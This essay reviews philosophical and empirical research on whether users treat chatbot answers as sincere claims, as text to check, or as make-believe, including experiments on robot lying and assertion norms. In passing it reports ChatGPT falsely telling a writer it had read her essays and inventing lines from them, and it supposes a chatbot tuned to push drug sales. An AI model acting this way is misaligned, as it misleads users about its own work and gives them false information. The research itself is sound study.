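# Do Users Take Chatbot Statements as Sincere Claims? The Empirical Evidence

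## The question and three ways to take a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a computer program that produces text in reply to what a person types. The best-known early one, ELIZA, dates from the 1960s and worked by simple pattern matching. Current systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of the replies. The replies look like the statements one person makes to another, but philosophers disagree about whether they are statements in that sense.

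How users take a chatbot's replies is a separate, empirical question. A user might take a reply as a claim, as generated text that she still has to check, or as part of a conversation she is only playing along with. Her construal of the reply is the kind of act or object she treats it as.

### One answer, three readings

Suppose a user takes a prescription medicine and has just bought a second medicine over the counter. She asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. The chatbot replies that she can, and the reply is false.

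On the claim reading, she thinks the system, or the company through the system, is presenting the answer as true. If she thinks the speaker is honest and knows about medicines, she takes the chatbot's word that the combination is safe. She has about as much reason to check the answer as she would a pharmacist's. When she falls ill, she complains that the chatbot, or the company, told her something false.

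On the text-to-check reading, the user treats the answer as machine output whose truth she has to establish by other means. She reads the leaflet in the box or phones the pharmacist, and bases her belief on that. If she skipped this step and fell ill, she would blame herself or complain of a bad product, as she might of a faulty thermometer. A record of accuracy can also serve as the "other means", so she need not check every answer. Someone who has used the same thermometer for years does not compare it with a second one each time. She might therefore take both pills without checking that answer, if a long run of good answers had persuaded her that the system is accurate.

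On the pretense reading, she treats the conversation as make-believe and does not think anyone has claimed anything. She types as if to a knowledgeable acquaintance and reads the reply as if the acquaintance had written it. Whether she then believes anything about the pills depends on why she is pretending. A person acting out a consultation for fun learns nothing about real medicines and does not expect to. A person who plays along because it is a convenient way to get information may well come to believe that the combination is safe. Either could complain that the product did not work, but neither could seriously complain that somebody misled her, since on her own view nobody told her anything.

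### Assertion, sincerity, trust and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that an asserter commits herself to the truth of what she says by explicitly presenting it as true. An assertion therefore makes the speaker answerable for what she says. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted anything. Philosophers also disagree about the norm of assertion, the standard a proper assertion has to meet, such as truth, knowledge or good reasons.

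Sincerity is saying only what one believes. A lie is an insincere assertion, so a user can take a chatbot's answer as a claim without thinking it sincere. The user in the example might suspect that the company had tuned its chatbot to encourage sales of over-the-counter drugs. If she suspects the answer is a lie, she is already taking it as a claim. Evidence that people distrust chatbots therefore doesn't show that they fail to take chatbots' answers as claims.

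Testimonial trust is believing something because a speaker vouched for it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of a student who tells him she comes from Vermont. He believes her, taking for granted that she knows where she is from and is being sincere. Reliance is acting on an output as one would on an instrument's reading, whether or not anyone vouched for it.

The usual way to tell trust from reliance is by what happens when things go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, or at least let down, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray her. In the medicines example, a user who feels let down by the chatbot seems to have trusted it as a speaker, while one who is merely annoyed seems to have relied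 on it as a device. The distinction is useful, but it concerns which response is appropriate, not how people actually respond. People shout at printers, so a user may be angry at a chatbot without thinking that anyone told her anything.

According to the same entry, past some point, the more closely you monitor a person, the less you trust them. That holds for chatbots too, but checking reveals little about whether users take an answer as a claim. Patients seek second opinions even when they fully understand that the first doctor was making a claim. Similarly, a user who checks a chatbot's answer may be treating it as raw output or as a claim from a speaker she has doubts about.

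### Whose claim it is

On the claim reading, the user may think either that the system itself told her the medicines were compatible or that the company told her so through the system. In the second case, she need not think the system has any beliefs.

Philosophers have developed the second idea as "proxy assertion." Williams and Bayne trace it to a 2013 proposal by Nickel, who gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Green and Michel later applied the idea to a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for them. Williams and Bayne object that usually no person or organization plays this role for a general-purpose chatbot, because no human chose or endorsed the particular sentence. A company that has endorsed every output in advance is a special case.

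That objection is about whether a company really speaks through its chatbot, but a user can believe that it does and be wrong. She seems more likely to believe it if she types her question into a pharmacy chain's own website than into a general assistant, but this is a guess that needs data. The two versions of the claim reading also assign blame differently. If the user thinks the system itself is making the claim, "the chatbot lied to me" can be a literal accusation. If she thinks the company is making it, her complaint is that the company gave her false information, which is stronger than saying that it sold her a poor product.

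### Mallory's fictionalism

The philosopher Fintan Mallory makes the fullest case for the pretense reading in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023). Fictionalism about chatbots is the view that engaging with their output as meaningful speech is a form of make-believe. Mallory starts from the point that most theories of what gives words their meaning imply that a chatbot's words have none. Some of these theories require the right causal links between a speaker's words and the things they name, some require an intention to communicate, and some require that the speaker follow social conventions, which she can do only if she could have done otherwise. Mallory takes it that chatbots meet none of these requirements. Yet a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. He thinks an adequate account has to fit how people actually engage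 with chatbots and explain how they can gain knowledge by doing so.

He draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which something is fictional when the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. A prop is a real object whose features determine what the players are supposed to imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Walton also considers cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. A passer-by can read and enjoy the story even though nobody wrote it.

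This supports Mallory's view because a prop can function in the game regardless of the intentions of whoever or whatever produced it. A chatbot's string of characters can therefore be literally meaningless but meaningful within the fiction. In the medicine case, the marks the system produced on the screen count, within the game, as a well-informed character telling the user that she can take both pills.

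So far this would not help anyone decide whether to take both pills. Walton separates games that people play for the sake of what they imagine from "prop-oriented" games, which they play for the sake of the prop. A child who pretends the couch is a fire engine cares about the fire engine, while someone who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot is using the boot to explain where Crotone is. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) give the example of a friend who directs your gaze upward from Orion's belt, though neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky. They prefer the term "world-oriented" because the game matters for the guidance it gives about the world outside it. If a user with a practical question about her medicines is playing a game at all, it is a game of this sort.

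The last step draws on existing theories to explain how people learn real facts from the make-believe. According to Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false and true only within the make-believe, yet listeners still learn when the film starts. On one theory, the listener uses the question at issue (when is the film?) to remove the false presupposition that Siri speaks, and keeps the rest. On another, the speaker moves a claim from the set of things true in the fiction to the set of things that the people in the conversation jointly accept. When the user tells her husband that the chatbot says the pills are fine together, he sets aside the pretense that the chatbot speaks and keeps the claim about the pills.

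Whether the exported claim deserves belief is a separate question, which Mallory leaves to the study of particular systems. He compares the case to a pocket calculator. No programmer intended the particular numeral on the display as an answer to the sum, but people treat it as one, and they are right to rely on it because the calculator's outputs consistently match the arithmetic.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) attributes to Ruyant a newer version of the view, which also treats chatbot outputs as props. Ruyant grants that the text becomes an email, a program or a piece of news when a person appropriates it. So in the medicine case, if the user drops "the chatbot says" and simply tells her husband that they can take the two pills together, she makes her own assertion and is responsible for it, however she took the chatbot's answer.

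Most of this is philosophy of language, which no survey could refute, but Mallory also makes a claim about users. He writes that delusion is "neither necessary nor even the norm" in people's dealings with chatbots. To show that it isn't necessary, he needs only a coherent account of how someone could use a chatbot without false beliefs, and he gives one. Whether it is the norm depends on how common it is, but he has no data on users and argues from plausibility instead. He says that people either literally believe they are engaging with agents, which would be mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, or make believe that they are, and that the second is more likely.

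The argument also does not cover every user. A user who treats the answer as text to check neither believes that an agent has addressed her nor pretends that one has. A user who takes the answer as the company's claim may be mistaken about the company, but she is not deluded about the machine. The argument depends on the premise that chatbot output is literally meaningless, which Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They hold that words get their ordinary meanings from their history and the conventions around them, so the producer does not need to intend anything. If they are right, the user can understand the sentence about her medicines and wonder whether it is true without imagining a speaker. Pretense would then be one possibility among several, and Mallory would need evidence that people actually pretend.

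Williams and Bayne raise a different objection, that fictionalism treats advanced chatbots like calculators when chatbots are in substance closer to human speakers. This objection is about chatbots, so it does not bear much on whether users are pretending.

The account is easier to believe but harder to test because, as Magnus and colleagues explain it, the user need not consciously pretend anything. She will typically weigh up the answer without reflection, just as people talk about Orion's belt without thinking about the fiction, but she can recognize the fiction if someone challenges her. To an observer, a user who has never noticed herself pretending looks just like one who believes. Challenging her doesn't settle which account is right, because a user with the text-to-check reading would also readily agree that nobody had told her anything. And a user who really did take the answer as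 a claim might say "of course it's only a program" once a researcher asks, to avoid looking foolish.

### Deluded users and users of instruments

The view that Mallory opposes goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist by turning patients' sentences back into questions. In his 1976 book, which Mallory quotes at length, Weizenbaum recalled how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and surely knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The term "ELIZA effect" later came to describe the tendency to assume that far more is going on inside such systems than actually is.

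Mallory replies that if the secretary had really believed DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she should also have held related beliefs, such as that she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching the computer off at night. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was typing about private matters and did not want a colleague watching, and that she was no more deluded than a theatergoer who cries when a character dies.

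This is a good way in principle to separate belief from imagination, since it considers what else the person believes and does. It is less convincing as a reading of the anecdote. A person writing in her diary may also want to be alone, without pretending that the diary listens. The secretary's request for privacy fits delusion, pretense and embarrassment about equally well, and Weizenbaum's story does not include her own account. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum was present and he was not, and says that his theory does not depend on the case. He also accepts that some users are deluded, and mentions the controversy over Google's LaMDA system, which one of the company's engineers claimed was sentient.

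The delusion view differs from the claim reading, although writers easily confuse the two. Weizenbaum worried that people took a program for something that understood them. The user with the medicines could take the answer as a claim without believing that the chatbot understands her, because she thinks the company vouches for the answer. She could also believe that it understands her and not care whether what it tells her is true, if all she wants is companionship.

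Magnus describes a much more detached attitude. When an online retailer's website shows that a product is out of stock, he believes it, acts on it and would report it to anyone who asked, but he would not be shocked to find out that it was wrong. He calls this trust in an everyday sense, and it doesn't require the machine to have a mind or him to pretend that it does. He asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that far. A retailer's stock page resembles an instrument reading, but it is also the shop telling its customers something. A customer who drove across town for an item that was not there would probably complain that the shop had said it was in stock. Belief without checking is therefore equally consistent with relying on a statement as an instrument reading and with taking it as a claim made by the company.

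Magnus's answer for chatbots is mostly negative. He considers five methods people use to judge a source and finds that nearly all of them work poorly on chatbots. The user with the medicines might be reassured that the reply reads as if a pharmacist had written it, but a chatbot's fluent style is not good evidence of knowledge. She might test the chatbot on a pair of drugs she already knows about, but the result would show little about the next pair. Asking a second chatbot adds almost nothing, and if she is going to ask a pharmacist anyway, it is unclear why she should consult the chatbot. She can safely reject an answer that is obviously absurd, but that is about the only check that still works. These arguments are about what users should do. As for what they will do, Magnus says only that he expects people who want a quick answer will often go no further than the chatbot.

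### What would tell the readings apart

Researchers in this literature often make claims about what ordinary people think, but they rarely support them with data. Stone and Stojnić write that most ordinary users take it as trivial that a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary meaning and expresses a true proposition. They cite a newspaper column by Ezra Klein, who reported that GPT-5 had found him almost a dozen children's camps, "all of them real". They may well be right, since their claim is only about meaning and truth, and a sentence can have both without anyone asserting it. But Klein's remark that the camps were real suggests that he looked them up, as the text-to-check reading would predict. Magnus and colleagues state that users treat chatbot outputs as if they were assertions, but they have no study to support this. They also caution that what people think of a chatbot's apologies on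 reflection may not match how they experience them during a conversation, and the same caution applies to its claims.

Empirical researchers have mostly measured things related to this question. Some run vignette experiments, in which participants judge short written scenarios that differ in one or two controlled details. Some study mental-state attribution, which is a person's judgment that a system believes, knows, intends or feels something. Others use stated measures, which record what people report about their trust or their checking, or revealed measures, which record what people do, such as revising an answer or opening a source. None of these methods directly measures how users construe a chatbot's answer, and each provides evidence about it only to the extent that the three readings predict different results.

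It can be hard to tell from a user's challenge how they take a chatbot's answers. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which ChatGPT was supposed to help her choose among her essays. Growing suspicious, she asked whether it was reading them. It replied that it was reading every word, and produced lines she had never written. Her question sounds like one put to a speaker whose honesty is in doubt, but a wary user could also ask it to test a tool, and someone playing along could ask it as part of the game.

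The table shows what each reading predicts for the user with the two medicines. Readings with the same letter in a column share a prediction, so that kind of observation cannot distinguish between them.

| Reading | Belief | Checking | Blame if the answer is false | Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim, the system's | Believes it on the system's word, if she trusts the system | Little if she trusts the speaker, more if she has doubts (a) | The system, for telling her something false | Asks the system to give reasons or take it back (d) |
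| Claim, the company's | Believes it on the company's word, if she trusts the company | Little if she trusts the speaker, more if she has doubts (a) | The company, for telling her something false | Asks the company to correct or stand by the answer |
| Text to check | Believes it once a source or the system's record supports it (e) | Looks it up, unless the system's record seems good enough (b) | Herself for not checking, or the company for a poor product (c) | Consults another source; grants that the system told her nothing (f) |
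| Pretense | None if she plays for fun; if she plays to learn, believes it when she thinks the system reliable (e) | None if she plays for fun; if she plays to learn, looks it up unless the record seems good enough (b) | Nobody for a false claim; perhaps the company for a poor product (c) | Within the game, asks for reasons (d); outside it, grants that the system told her nothing (f) |

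## Experiments on whether machines can lie and when they should speak

Researchers can learn something about how people interpret a machine's statements by asking them whether it lied. On most accounts, a lie is an insincere claim, so if the user with the two medicines says that the chatbot lied to her, she seems to have taken its answer as a claim. She would not ordinarily call a faulty thermometer a liar, even if it misled her. *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?* (2021) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies if they explicitly express something they believe to be false.

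If people say that a speaker lied, it doesn't strictly follow that they think the speaker made a claim. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary speakers also call some insincere questions lies. An example would be a colleague who asks "Have you met the new director yet?" when he knows that there is no new director and wants you to think there is. Participants still chose "lie" when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead. So people who say "lie" think somebody tried to pass something off as true, which is close to making a claim but not quite the same. A judgment that someone didn't lie shows much less about whether they made a claim, because people can make false claims without lying, as a pharmacist does when giving wrong advice in good faith.

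### Kneer's hotel receptionist

In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer tested whether people apply the word "lie" to a robot. He preregistered the experiment, meaning that before he ran it, he recorded the design and the rules for excluding participants. In his story, a hotel receptionist named Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and does not want to see anyone. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but answers, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

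Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others read that he was an advanced AI robot that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether Ken's answer was false. Mary is in her office in one version, but in the other she has gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge, so his answer is true by accident.

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. Each person read one of the four versions and answered yes or no to whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he actually deceived the guest. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much blame he deserved.

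When the answer was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read the true versions, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of eleven points. Nearly everyone thought Ken had actually deceived the guest when the answer was false, but fewer than 20% thought so when it was true. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. They blamed both more when the answer was false, although Ken's belief and aim were the same in both versions.

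Kneer concludes that whether Ken is a human or a robot barely affects judgments of his intention to deceive, but the results support this only for the false answer. For the accidentally true answer, Kneer's regression coefficients imply that about 97% of participants thought the human intended to deceive and about 78% thought the robot did, a highly significant difference. In that version the guest hears nothing false, so participants have little to judge by except what they think was in Ken's mind.

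A participant who thought that robots merely produce output could have answered that the robot did not lie and given it the lowest blame score. Only 8% denied that the robot lied when its answer was false, which is evidence against the text-to-check reading for the robot in the story. But Kneer wrote the story so that the robot "thinks" Mary is in her office and "knows" her habits. Participants only had to apply the word "lie" to a character who says the opposite of what he thinks, without deciding whether a machine can believe anything.

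The result does not rule out the pretense reading either, because participants who went along with a story about a thinking robot would give the same answers as those who took it literally. Every question was about Ken, so no one could answer that the hotel had lied through him.

The robot was also imaginary. The paper appeared in October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few participants are likely to have had a long conversation with a machine. Kneer called for replications with other stories and for laboratory experiments with physical robots.

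### Three kinds of robot deception

Asking whether a machine lied is more informative than asking whether it was "deceptive". Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, analyzed answers from 498 people, each of whom read one of three stories. In the first, a household robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago but tells her he will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films the guest. In the third, a robot that has no feelings complains that it will be sore tomorrow after helping a shop worker carry a couch.

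Participants rated the secret filming the most deceptive, at 78 out of 100, compared with 62 for the answer to Maria and 60 for the complaint about soreness. They also disapproved of the filming most, rating it −75 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with −39 for the complaint and +23 for the answer to Maria. Many justified that answer as a way to spare her pain or prevent harm.

The filming robot, however, said nothing to the guest. If people find a silent camera more deceptive than a false answer, then calling a machine deceptive doesn't show that they took it to be making a claim. In each of the two stories where the robot spoke, about 55% called its behavior deceptive, and the rest split almost evenly between "no" and "not sure". That is far below Kneer's 92%, but the two figures are hard to compare because Rosero and colleagues asked a different question and offered an unsure option,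 and the robot in Maria's story had a kind motive. They also didn't test a version with a human carer, so nobody knows whether participants would have judged a person differently.

The written comments bear more directly on how people construed the robot's statements. Asked how they would justify what the robot did, some participants mentioned its programming or said that a robot cannot deceive. About 8% did so after reading about Maria, where the robot talked about somebody's husband, compared with 28% after reading about the couch, where it talked about its own feelings. These participants seem closer to the text-to-check reading, or at least unwilling to treat the robot as a speaker. A person may well accept a machine's statements about the world as claims while treating "I'm sore" as a recorded phrase.

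Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone else had engaged in deception. In both stories with a speaking robot, at least three quarters of participants named nobody else. In the filming story, most named another party, usually the owner of the property. So when the robot spoke, most participants did not think its maker or owner was deceiving anyone through it. This is weak evidence against the company version of the claim reading. The robots had bodies, though, and participants did not learn which company had made the two that spoke. Rosero told Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, that vignettes provide baseline findings that further experiments can confirm or dispute. He expects live or simulated encounters to reveal more about how people perceive robot deception.

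### False answers without a lie

Both Ken and Maria's robot know the truth and say something else. A chatbot that gets a drug interaction wrong usually isn't doing this, or at least the user can see no sign that it is. Developers call many such errors "hallucinations". *Deception detection in educational AI* defines lying in a way that excludes a robot's false statements if they result from ignorance or false belief.

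A user who accepted that definition could take a hallucinated answer as a serious claim and still call it an error. A user who treated the answer as raw text to check would also call it an error. A survey asking whether hallucinations are lies or errors would therefore help distinguish these users only if many people chose "lie".

Williams and Bayne draw a different conclusion from the word "hallucination", which researchers use for falsehoods that a model presents as facts. They argue that researchers therefore already presuppose that some outputs present things as facts. That seems right about the usage, but it concerns specialists, and it is weak evidence even of what they believe, since people can keep using a convenient term without accepting everything it implies.

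A direct test of the claim reading would describe a chatbot making an honest mistake and ask participants what the chatbot did. They might choose between "the chatbot claimed that the medicines were safe together", "the company claimed it through the chatbot" and "the chatbot produced a false sentence, but nobody claimed anything". The same participants, or a matched group, would also judge a pharmacist and a printed leaflet. Without those comparisons, "claimed" would be hard to interpret, because people readily say that a leaflet claims something. Kneer's question about lying is closer to such a test than a question about deceptiveness, but his experiment used an insincere robot, so it didn't cover the honest mistakes that matter most for chatbots.

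### The airport-gate study

Research on norms of assertion, the standards for when a speaker may properly say something, does cover honest mistakes. Kneer, now at the University of Graz in Austria, leads a project that compares the standards people apply to humans and to chatbots. More than 3,000 people took part in a preliminary study, according to a news item from the university. They imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of their flight to Paris and being told "Gate 42". The table gives the four cases and the judgments the university reports.

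| Basis for the answer | Is it true? | From a person | From a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guess | No | Fails | Fails |
| The flight normally leaves from gate 42 | No | Passes | Fails |
| A guess | Yes | Fails | No separate result |
| Knowledge | Yes | Passes | Passes |

The second row shows the finding. Participants judged that a person with a good reason for saying "Gate 42" had communicated successfully, even though the passenger would have gone to the wrong gate. They judged that a chatbot had not, because they accepted only correct and truthful information from it. Kneer described the same result in the abstract of a talk, *Norms in Human-AI Assertion* (Instituto de Filosofia da Universidade do Porto, 2025). He holds that a human needs good reasons for an assertion, though it may still be false, and that "a more stringent norm" seems to apply to sophisticated chatbots.

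None of the four papers listed so far on HERA's *NIHAI*, the project's page at a European research program for the humanities, reports the gate study. HERA says the comparisons between chatbots and human speakers are ongoing and that papers are in preparation. For now, the only sources for the finding are the news item and the abstract, which give neither percentages nor the wording of the questions.

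Without those details, readers cannot tell how large the gap is or which stricter standard participants applied. The university's summary could mean that they required only truth, in which case a chatbot's lucky guess would pass, or that they required knowledge, in which case it would fail.

The word "successful" is also hard to interpret. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili distinguish whether an assertion was permissible from whether it succeeded, and argue that truth matters only for success. On their view, a person who gives a false answer for good reasons has done nothing improper, but the assertion has failed. Yet the news item reports that participants counted this case as a success. Perhaps the university used "successful" loosely for "appropriate", or perhaps participants don't make the same distinction. The distinction matters for how users interpret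 chatbot statements, because a passenger can think that a chatbot failed her without thinking that it broke a rule for speakers.

### What people require of a human speaker

The comparison also depends on the findings about humans, which researchers dispute. *The norm of assertion* (Kneer, 2018) reports a series of experiments supporting a justification norm, on which a speaker needs good reasons but need not be right. In one, June looks at a station clock and tells a friend on the phone that it is 5:30. The clock stopped weeks ago, and the actual time is 4:18. Fewer than a quarter of participants thought June knew the time, but 85% thought it appropriate or permissible for her to say what she said. When Kneer asked instead whether she *should* say it, 65% agreed.

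Kneer (2021) later extended the work to three countries in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*. Participants read a story about Bob, who has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. In one version, she has changed to a German car, so his belief is false. In each country, between 75% and 83% of the participants who read that version thought Bob should still say that Jill drives an American car.

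The second study in that paper is the forerunner of the Graz experiment. A traveler asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. At least 96% of participants in each country accepted his answer when he had found the flight in the departure list, but at most 12% did when he had only a hunch.

John Turri, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Waterloo, holds that assertions should express knowledge, and therefore that they should be true. He allows exceptions to this rule, just as the rule that parents should pay attention to their children allows them to sleep. His main objection to Kneer's 2018 experiments is that when participants can choose only "should" or "should not", some answer from the speaker's point of view. For example, they might answer that Bob should say the car is American because he thinks it is.

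Turri's *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* gave some participants a choice between "actually should" and "only thinks he should" instead of the plain options. Acceptance of Bob's false answer fell from 93% with the plain options to 22% with the new ones, and attributions of knowledge fell from 60% to 2%. Kneer had used plain options for what Bob should say and contrasting ones for what Bob knows, so part of the gap Kneer found between the two judgments came from the format.

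*Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a later defense of the same position, returns to one of Turri's earlier stories. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she has a particular Rolex, and the inventory shows that she does. 93% of participants thought she should tell the guest she has it when the inventory was right, and 19% thought so when it was wrong. Another experiment tested whether people judge justification independently of truth. With plain answer options, 98% thought Maria's evidence justified her in saying she had the watch when she did have it, and 40% thought so when she did not. If that is typical, a norm requiring good reasons already partly requires truth.

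The table collects the rates at which participants accepted an answer that was false but well supported.

| Experiment | What participants judged | Accepted the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kneer, stopped clock | June "should say" it | 65% |
| Kneer, stopped clock | It is "appropriate" or "permitted" to say it | 85% |
| Kneer, Jill's car, three countries | Bob "should say" it | 75–83% |
| Turri, Jill's car | Bob "should" or "should not" say it | 93% |
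| Turri, Jill's car | Bob "actually should" or "only thinks he should" say it | 22% |
| *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, watch inventory | Maria "should" tell her guest, yes or no | 19% |

The answer options cannot be the whole explanation, because the watch experiment used a plain yes or no and still produced a low figure. The stories may also matter. Readers are told that Bob is unaware of Jill's new car and that June does not know the clock has stopped, which invites them to take the speaker's perspective. In the watch story, they learn only that the inventory is wrong. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* raises a related objection to another team's version of the watch story, which pointed out Maria's ignorance. Kneer and Marsili review the wider dispute and conclude that the evidence does not support a rule requiring truth, though Kneer is not neutral in it.

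If Turri is right about humans, Kneer's description of the Graz result has to change. A person's well-supported false answer would also break the norm, and participants would be excusing the person more readily than the chatbot rather than applying a different norm. The gap could remain if participants answered the same question about both, but its size would depend heavily on the wording. With options like "actually should", acceptance for the human might already be so low that acceptance for the chatbot could not be much lower.

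Turri's diagnosis also suggests how a gap could arise without any special norm for chatbots. Participants may excuse the person at the counter because they can imagine the situation from his perspective. The flight normally leaves from gate 42, so it makes sense for him to say so. They may be unsure whether a chatbot has a perspective to imagine, and so judge its answer by whether it was true. If so, their stricter judgment of the chatbot reflects what they think about its mind, and does not show whether they took its answer as a claim.

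### A stricter norm or an accurate instrument

Kneer describes the result as a stricter norm of assertion for chatbots. That presupposes that participants treated the chatbot as a speaker making sincere claims and held it to a higher standard than a person, perhaps because they expected it to have access to every timetable.

But people also demand accuracy from instruments. When a departures board shows the wrong gate, passengers object because the gate is wrong, without asking whether the board had good reasons for showing it. If participants thought of the chatbot in the same way, they would reject its false answer without holding it to any norm for speakers. This explanation fits the text-to-check reading and predicts the reported result just as well.

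The University of Graz news item also reports that people lose all trust in a chatbot when they realize that it may be giving false information deliberately. This could support the speaker explanation, since nobody suspects a departures board of acting deliberately. But people might instead attribute the deception to the company and see the chatbot only as the means, just as a driver would lose all trust in a fuel gauge if she learned that the manufacturer had rigged it.

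HERA reports another finding from the project. Participants favored the fair choice more often for an AI system than for a human when that choice meant less benefit overall. So people can hold AI and humans to different standards on matters unrelated to accuracy. This makes a special norm for chatbots' statements more plausible, but it does not show that such a norm exists, because the finding concerns decisions about who gets what rather than statements.

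The experiments need a comparison with a device that gives the same information. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the argument that if an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion, the same announcement made by a computer should be one too. An experiment could use such an automatic announcement as a control. Participants would judge the same wrong gate, given for the same reason, from a clerk, a chatbot, an automatic announcement and a display board. If they judged the chatbot like the board and were lenient only with the clerk, the accuracy that people expect of instruments would be enough to explain the Graz result. If they judged the chatbot more harshly than the board, that expectation would not be enough.

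Researchers would also have to control for expected competence. HERA mentions a preprint by Kneer, Loi and Christen that compares trust in an AI system with trust in a human expert of equal ability. A gate study could equalize ability by telling participants that the clerk and the chatbot use the same timetable and are right equally often. Any remaining gap could not then come from a belief that chatbots are better informed.

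University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* lists several factors to track, including the system's perceived agency, how much people project a mind onto it, its role and the stakes. If people who saw the chatbot as more of an agent were also stricter with it, that would support the speaker explanation. The reverse pattern would be harder to interpret. People who saw little agency in the chatbot might be strict because they took it for an instrument, or because they could not imagine its point of view and so could not excuse it.

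It might also help to ask participants what a chatbot should do after a mistake, such as whether it ought to take back "Gate 42", but experimenters would need to ask the same question about a human speaker. Williams and Bayne note that people expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons and retract it if others show that it is unsupported. Yet Kneer and Marsili conclude from the existing experiments that people do not require even human speakers to retract a statement simply because it turns out to be false. Participants who say the chatbot need not retract its statement might therefore be treating it as they would a human speaker.

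The Graz data may already contain a better test. The chatbot's answer is false in two of the cases, one where it guessed and one where it had a good reason for its answer. Participants who rated the second answer higher would be giving the chatbot credit for its reasons, as they do with people, while those who rated the two the same would be judging it only by whether its answer was true, as they would judge a departures board.

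## What mental states people attribute to chatbots

A pharmacist who sincerely tells a customer that two medicines are safe together believes that they are, and a customer who thinks he is sincere thinks he believes it. Likewise, a user who asks a chatbot about the medicines and takes the answer as its own sincere claim should be willing to say that the chatbot believes it. Psychologists have asked thousands of people what mental states chatbots have, which indirectly tests whether people take chatbots to be sincere.

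The test gives stronger evidence when people deny that the chatbot has beliefs than when they grant it. Someone who denies it can't consistently take an answer as the chatbot's own sincere claim, though she can still take it as a claim by the company. Someone who grants it may or may not think that the chatbot claims anything, just as people say that a dog believes there is a cat up the tree without thinking that the dog has claimed so.

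### Surveys about consciousness

Several later studies build on Colombatto and Fleming's survey in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). In July 2023, they asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as feelings and sensations. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). About two thirds chose a number above 1. People who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it.

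The ratings do not support Colombatto's statement, in a University of Waterloo news release, that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". The average was about 26, and a participant who chose 5 counts toward the two thirds even if they meant that ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious. It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* explains them as degrees of confidence. But in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, Colombatto describes some people as attributing "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT and others as thinking it is as conscious as a human. So a rating of 5 could mean that ChatGPT has a small chance of being fully conscious, or that it is definitely conscious but only slightly.

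Other surveys with the same kind of scale give similar results. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* found that 74% of 1,736 respondents in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. The figure is lower when the question is blunter. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) cites the Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point "believed their AI chatbot to be sentient or conscious". The samples differ, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that many people who pick a number above 1 on the scale would not say they believe chatbots are conscious.

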